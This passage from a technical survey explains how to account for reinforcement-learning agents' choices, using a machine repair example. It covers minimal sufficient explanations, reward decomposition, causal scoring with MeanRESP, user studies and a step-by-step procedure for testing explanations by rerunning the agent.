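| Impatient (γ = 0.90) | 14 | 12.86 | run |
| Repair-averse | 21 | 20 | run |
| Pessimistic | 14 | 13.33 | run |

Each row uses the agent's own rewards, model and discount factor. The investigator can trace the pessimistic agent's 13.33 to its belief about wear, because a Good machine earns 4 more per step and the agent expects it to last 1/0.3 steps.

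These figures explain the choice, given the agent's model and objective, but not why the repair-averse agent treats a repair as a cost of 15. A designer may have wanted to discourage needless repairs or typed the wrong number.

An agent's action values can explain its choice even if they are wrong. The greedy learner that got stuck valued running a Worn machine at about 4.1 and repairing it at −0.8, so it ran the machine. Those values fully explain its choice, but the −0.8 came from a single update early in training. To judge whether the values are accurate, the investigator would also need to know how often the agent had tried each action.

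### Minimal sufficient explanations

Numbers like 14 and 15 mean little to someone unfamiliar with value functions. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) instead describes how often an action is likely to lead to situations that matter. The method relies on a discounted value being the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state times the expected discounted number of visits to it.

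1. Group the states by the reward they give. For each group, compute the expected number of visits if the agent takes the recommended action and then follows the best policy.
2. Multiply each number of visits by the group's reward.
3. Rank the groups by how much the total would fall if their reward were replaced by the lowest possible one.
4. Add groups to the explanation in that order, counting all the others at the lowest reward, until the total exceeds the value of every other action.
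5. Put each group into a fixed sentence that gives the number of visits and compares it with the other actions.

The result is sufficient because the listed groups prove that the action is best even if everything else turns out as badly as possible. It is minimal because the method stops as soon as it has that proof.

For a Worn machine at γ = 0.95, repairing leads to about 16 runs of a Good machine and 4 repairs, including the first, for a value of 127.4. Running first and then repairing leads to about 15.2 Good runs and is worth 127.0. Repairs already give the lowest reward, so counting them at that reward doesn't change the value, and the 16 Good runs are a sufficient explanation by themselves. Khan and colleagues use the phrase "as high as any other action" when the recommended action has the higher count but not by a wide margin, so the owner would read that repairing leads to about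 16 Good runs, as high as any other action. This is a valid proof for someone who knows the rewards, but it leaves out the cost of the repair and hides the comparison the owner asked for.

The method covers finite-horizon and discounted problems but doesn't carry over directly to average reward, because the long-run frequencies are 5/6 and 1/6 whichever action the agent takes first. We can instead use the differences between repairing now and waiting a step. Repairing now adds an expected 5/6 of a Good run and 1/6 of a repair, and removes one Worn run. The difference in reward is 8.33 − 1.33 − 6 = 1, the same margin as before.

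Khan and colleagues tested the method on a program that recommends university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. Explanations of the course program's recommendations needed one reason in 134 of the 182 states they tried and two in the other 48. Explanations of the handwashing program's prompts never needed more than 6 of the 19 possible reasons. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

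### Splitting the reward into types

A racing agent may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle, and the total value it assigns to swerving doesn't show which. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the reward into types that mean something to people and learns separate action values for each type. These add up to the ordinary action value.

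They use discounted values, but the idea also works for average reward. Here is the comparison between repairing and running, with the machine's reward split into output and repair costs.

| Reward type | Difference now | Difference later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −6 | +8.33 | +2.33 |
| Repair costs | −8 | +6.67 | −1.33 |
| Both | −14 | +15 | +1 |

Repairing now rather than at the next step raises income from output by 2.33 and spending on repairs by 1.33. An owner can understand this without knowing what a bias is.

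With many types, the list becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by keeping the fewest advantages that outweigh the chosen action's combined disadvantages, and the fewest disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. Suppose the advantages are 5, 3 and 1 and the disadvantages are 5.5 and 0.5. The disadvantages total 6, so the explanation keeps the advantages of 5 and 3. It keeps only the disadvantage of 5.5, because that alone outweighs either advantage by itself. The explanation therefore has three reasons instead of five.

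The separate values must all be calculated for the same future actions. An earlier algorithm, HRA, calculates each type's values as if the agent will do whatever is best for that type alone. For the machine, it would calculate the output values as if the agent always repairs and the cost values as if it never does. Together they would add up to 8.33 per step, although no policy earns more than 7. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by finding the next action with the highest total value and using that action to update every type's values. They prove that, for agents that store their values in a table, each type's values then converge to the correct ones.

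They checked this in a small grid world where they could compute the exact values. With small neural networks, their method learned values with almost no error, while HRA's were far off. Standing next to the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. It expected to collect both the treasure and some gold if it stayed, because its gold values were calculated as if it would go to the gold next, and its treasure values as if it would go to the treasure.

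Decomposition can also expose problems with shaping rewards. If a potential-shaping bonus has its own type and the values are correct, that type adds the same amount to every action in a state, so its difference between any two actions is zero. A nonzero difference means that either the values are wrong or the bonus is not true potential shaping.

### Causes inside the planner

Visits and reward types describe the future the agent expects, but a factor outside that future can still determine its choice. An agent that always repairs never collects the reward of 6 for running a Worn machine, so Khan and colleagues' list of visits omits that reward. But at γ = 0.95, raising it from 6 to 6.4 would make the agent stop repairing.

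Nashed and colleagues look for such factors directly, both in the 2025 article and in a shorter preprint, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022). They build a structural causal model of the planner's calculation. In the previous section these models computed what the machine would do next. Here the variables are the rewards, transition probabilities and state values, the equations are those of value iteration, and the outcome is the chosen action. Their main algorithm, MeanRESP, works roughly as follows:

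1. Choose which quantities may count as causes, such as the features of the current state or the rewards, and hold the rest fixed.
2. Give one of these quantities every other value in its range and see whether the action changes.
3. If it never does, change one other quantity as well, then two, and so on. Each time, check that the action would have stayed the same if the first quantity had kept its real value.
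4. Score the quantity by the share of changes that alter the action, divided by one plus the number of other quantities changed.

The third step matters when an action has two sufficient reasons. Suppose an agent repairs whenever the machine is Worn or the warning light is on, and today both are true. Changing either one alone would not change the action, so a simple what-if test finds no cause. But with the light off, the action depends on the machine's condition, so the condition still counts as a cause, with a lower score, and so does the light by the same reasoning.

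In one example, a robot crosses a grid with four goals and breaks down if it goes too long without service. When a repair earned −1, the reward at the first goal was one cause of the robot's move left. When a repair earned 2, that goal's reward was no longer a cause, because the robot planned to stay at a service point and collect the repair reward repeatedly. Nashed and colleagues treat this as a sign that the objective was badly specified. In another case, the move left would probably take the robot to the second goal, but the first goal contributed most to the move's expected value, so the most likely consequence of an action may be a poor explanation for it.

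The scores depend on the ranges of values the analyst considers. The average-reward agent stops repairing when a repair costs more than 14. If the analyst considers whole-number costs from 0 to 20, six of the 21 values change the action and the score is 0.29. With costs up to 40, the score is 0.63 for the same machine and agent. An analyst should report either the range with the score or the cost at which the agent switches.

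Different definitions of a cause also lead to different results. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of their score with Shapley values, a common way to divide a model's output among its inputs. On four simulated tasks, the lists of the most important causes differed by about 10–20% on average, and the two versions of the score sometimes agreed less with each other than with the Shapley values. The exact calculation becomes very slow as the number of variables grows. A version based on random sampling is much faster and never identifies a false cause under their definition, but it can miss real ones.

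### Chains of effects, beliefs and goals

Many learning agents have no planner to analyse. For these, Madumal and colleagues proposed in 2020 to learn a causal model during training. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which, and the program fits an equation to each link. For the machine, the graph might run from repair to condition to output to income. The answer to "why repair?" traces this chain to income, and the answer to "why not run?" compares the expected results of repairing and running. Nashed and colleagues object that the method requires strong assumptions, including a correct graph supplied in advance.

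A more basic limitation is that the chain explains why a repair is useful, which may not be why the agent chose it. An agent that has learned to repair whenever the warning light comes on would get the same explanation. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that other methods also build an approximate model of the agent and generate explanations from it. In each case, someone has to check that the approximation is accurate for the action being explained.

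Agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals avoid this problem because their programs use those beliefs and goals to select each action. One example is Ancona and colleagues' cleaning robot, whose log lists its beliefs and plans. If the machine's agent worked this way, an explanation program would start from the repair and look up the plan that called for it, the goal that the plan served, the belief that allowed the plan to start ("the machine is Worn") and the gauge reading behind that belief. To answer "why not run?", it would look for the condition that ruled out the other plan. The answer is accurate as far as the trace is complete, but it can't go further back than the programmer's rules. If the rule is "repair when Worn", the trace contains no calculation of whether repairing is worth the money.

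### What people prefer

Several studies asked people to judge explanations.

| Study | Participants | Task | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 37 computer science students | Read five course recommendations, three with generated explanations and two with advisers' explanations | Students' own ratings, and whether they changed their minds | Students understood 59% of the generated explanations without further information, and an explanation changed their minds in 9 of the 26 cases where they had disagreed at first |
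| Nashed and colleagues (2022) | 189 people in the US and Canada | Watched three clips of a simulated car and ranked seven explanations for each | Ranking by how much an explanation would help someone understand the car | People preferred MeanRESP's explanations to those from older methods that used the same kind of information |
| Nashed and colleagues (2025), second study | About 200 people, told that they were either passengers or drivers | Read one explanation after each clip | Ratings of trust, understanding and need on a five-point scale | Passengers and drivers clearly differed only on explanations about future states |

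In the ranking study, the kind of information in an explanation mattered as well as the method. An older method that cited features of the current situation did better than MeanRESP's explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities. MeanRESP's causal explanations could also contain more detail. In one pair, the older method cited only the car's lane, while MeanRESP also cited a possible collision and an empty lane to the right. People may have liked the extra detail whether or not it came from a causal analysis.

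Most students in Khan and colleagues' study found the human advisers' explanations easier to understand than the program's, and many wanted the program to consider their interests and career plans. Students also kept asking why one choice was better than another, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to compare the recommended courses with the student's own choice.

None of the measures in the table shows whether an explanation is true. In the second car study, ratings of trust and understanding rose together, but people could also trust a false explanation and feel they understood it. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing understanding in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* by studying how well people could identify an agent's priorities. In two studies, reward decomposition helped more than a summary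 of the agent's behaviour in important states. Adding the summary helped when the agent's preferences were nearly equal.

### Testing an explanation by rerunning the agent

To test whether an explanation matches the agent's calculation, the investigator can change the factor it cites and rerun the agent. If the agent repaired because the machine was Worn, it should not repair a Good one. The investigator should also change factors the explanation leaves out. If switching off the warning light stops the repair, the explanation was incomplete or wrong.

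For a planner, the investigator can work out in advance how large each change has to be. The average-reward agent should stop repairing at these points if everything else stays the same.

| Factor | Actual value | The agent should stop repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for running a Good machine | 10 | below 8.8 |
| Reward for running a Worn machine | 6 | above 7 |
| Cost of a repair | 8 | above 14 |
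| Chance of wear | 0.20 | above 0.286 |

Raising the cost of a repair to 12 would not change the agent's choice, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that cost doesn't matter. Raising it to 15 gives a fair test. If the agent still repairs at 15, it uses a different cost or objective from the one in the explanation. When either of two reasons is enough to produce an action, changing only one may not change the action, so the investigator should test them together as well as separately.

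An investigator can change the observed state just by querying the policy again, but changing a reward or a probability requires rerunning the planner or, if the agent learns, retraining it. Training is partly random, so a single retrained agent can't show whether the new reward changed the policy. The greedy learner's estimates might have led it to a different policy with the same rewards if it had happened to run the machine under slightly different conditions after its first repair. The investigator should retrain several agents with the old reward and several with the new one, then compare how often each group repairs.

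The altered inputs should also be realistic. A neural network may react oddly to a combination of readings that never occurs, such as a machine that produces perfect items while its gauge reads "Worn". A changed action would then show how the network handles unfamiliar inputs, which may have little to do with why it chose the original action.

### Policies that store no model or values

Some learned policies take in the state and return only an action or its probability, so they have no separate rewards or transition probabilities to change. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of such a policy is in practice limited to the features of the state. It might show that the agent repaired the machine because it was Worn, but not why the agent repairs Worn machines.

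One response is to plan for explanations before training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a separate value estimate for each type of reward to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value estimate together. This can help designers diagnose training problems. But the finished policy usually chooses actions without using the value estimates, so it may not choose the action with the highest value. If running has the higher value but the policy chooses repair, the estimates can't explain that choice.

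Another response is to estimate the values afterwards by simulating each action many times and letting the policy continue from there. For an agent that never repairs, the simulations would show that a single repair gains 6 overall, because it costs 14 and the Good steps that follow bring in 20. Like off-policy evaluation, this method shows that the agent's choice loses money but not why the agent made it.

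Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, also use simulation. They sample alternative versions of events from a model that predicts future states, then use the samples to rank the causes of a decision. This method needs a good predictive model but no causal graph drawn in advance.

Other researchers fit a small decision tree to the policy and explain the tree. A tree that agrees with the policy in 95% of states can be a useful summary, but it doesn't help explain an action taken in the other 5%. These methods make learned policies easier to study, but they don't recover a calculation that the policy never stored. For a single action, testing the policy itself seems more reliable than explaining the tree.

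*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain actions by the states they are expected to lead to and 10 that use expected rewards, often by decomposing them. Several combine decomposition with another method. An earlier survey, also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), concludes that reward-based explanations may help laypeople understand a policy but don't give people enough to act on. A switching point is one useful addition because it gives the owner something to change.

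### A procedure for an investigator

1. Write down the state as the agent saw it, the action it took and the alternative. Specify what the agent would have done after the alternative.
2. Load the version of the policy that was in force and check that it could have produced the logged action. If the log marks the action as random exploration, the explanation is the exploration rule, and there is no preference to explain.
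3. Compare the two actions' values, split into reward now and reward later, and by type if the agent stores types.
4. Check the values against the agent's model or a simulation, and find out how often the agent tried each action. If a value is wrong, look for the cause in the model or the training record.
5. Change each factor in the proposed explanation far enough that the action should change, and rerun the agent. Do the same with a few factors that the explanation leaves out.
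6. Report the factors that pass, the points at which the agent switches, and the objective and model that the calculation used.

Two sentences could explain the repair at the start of this section to the owner: "The agent maximises the long-run average reward and puts the chance of wear at 0.20, so it calculated that a repair would cost 14 now and bring 15 later. It would have run the machine if it had put that chance above 0.286."
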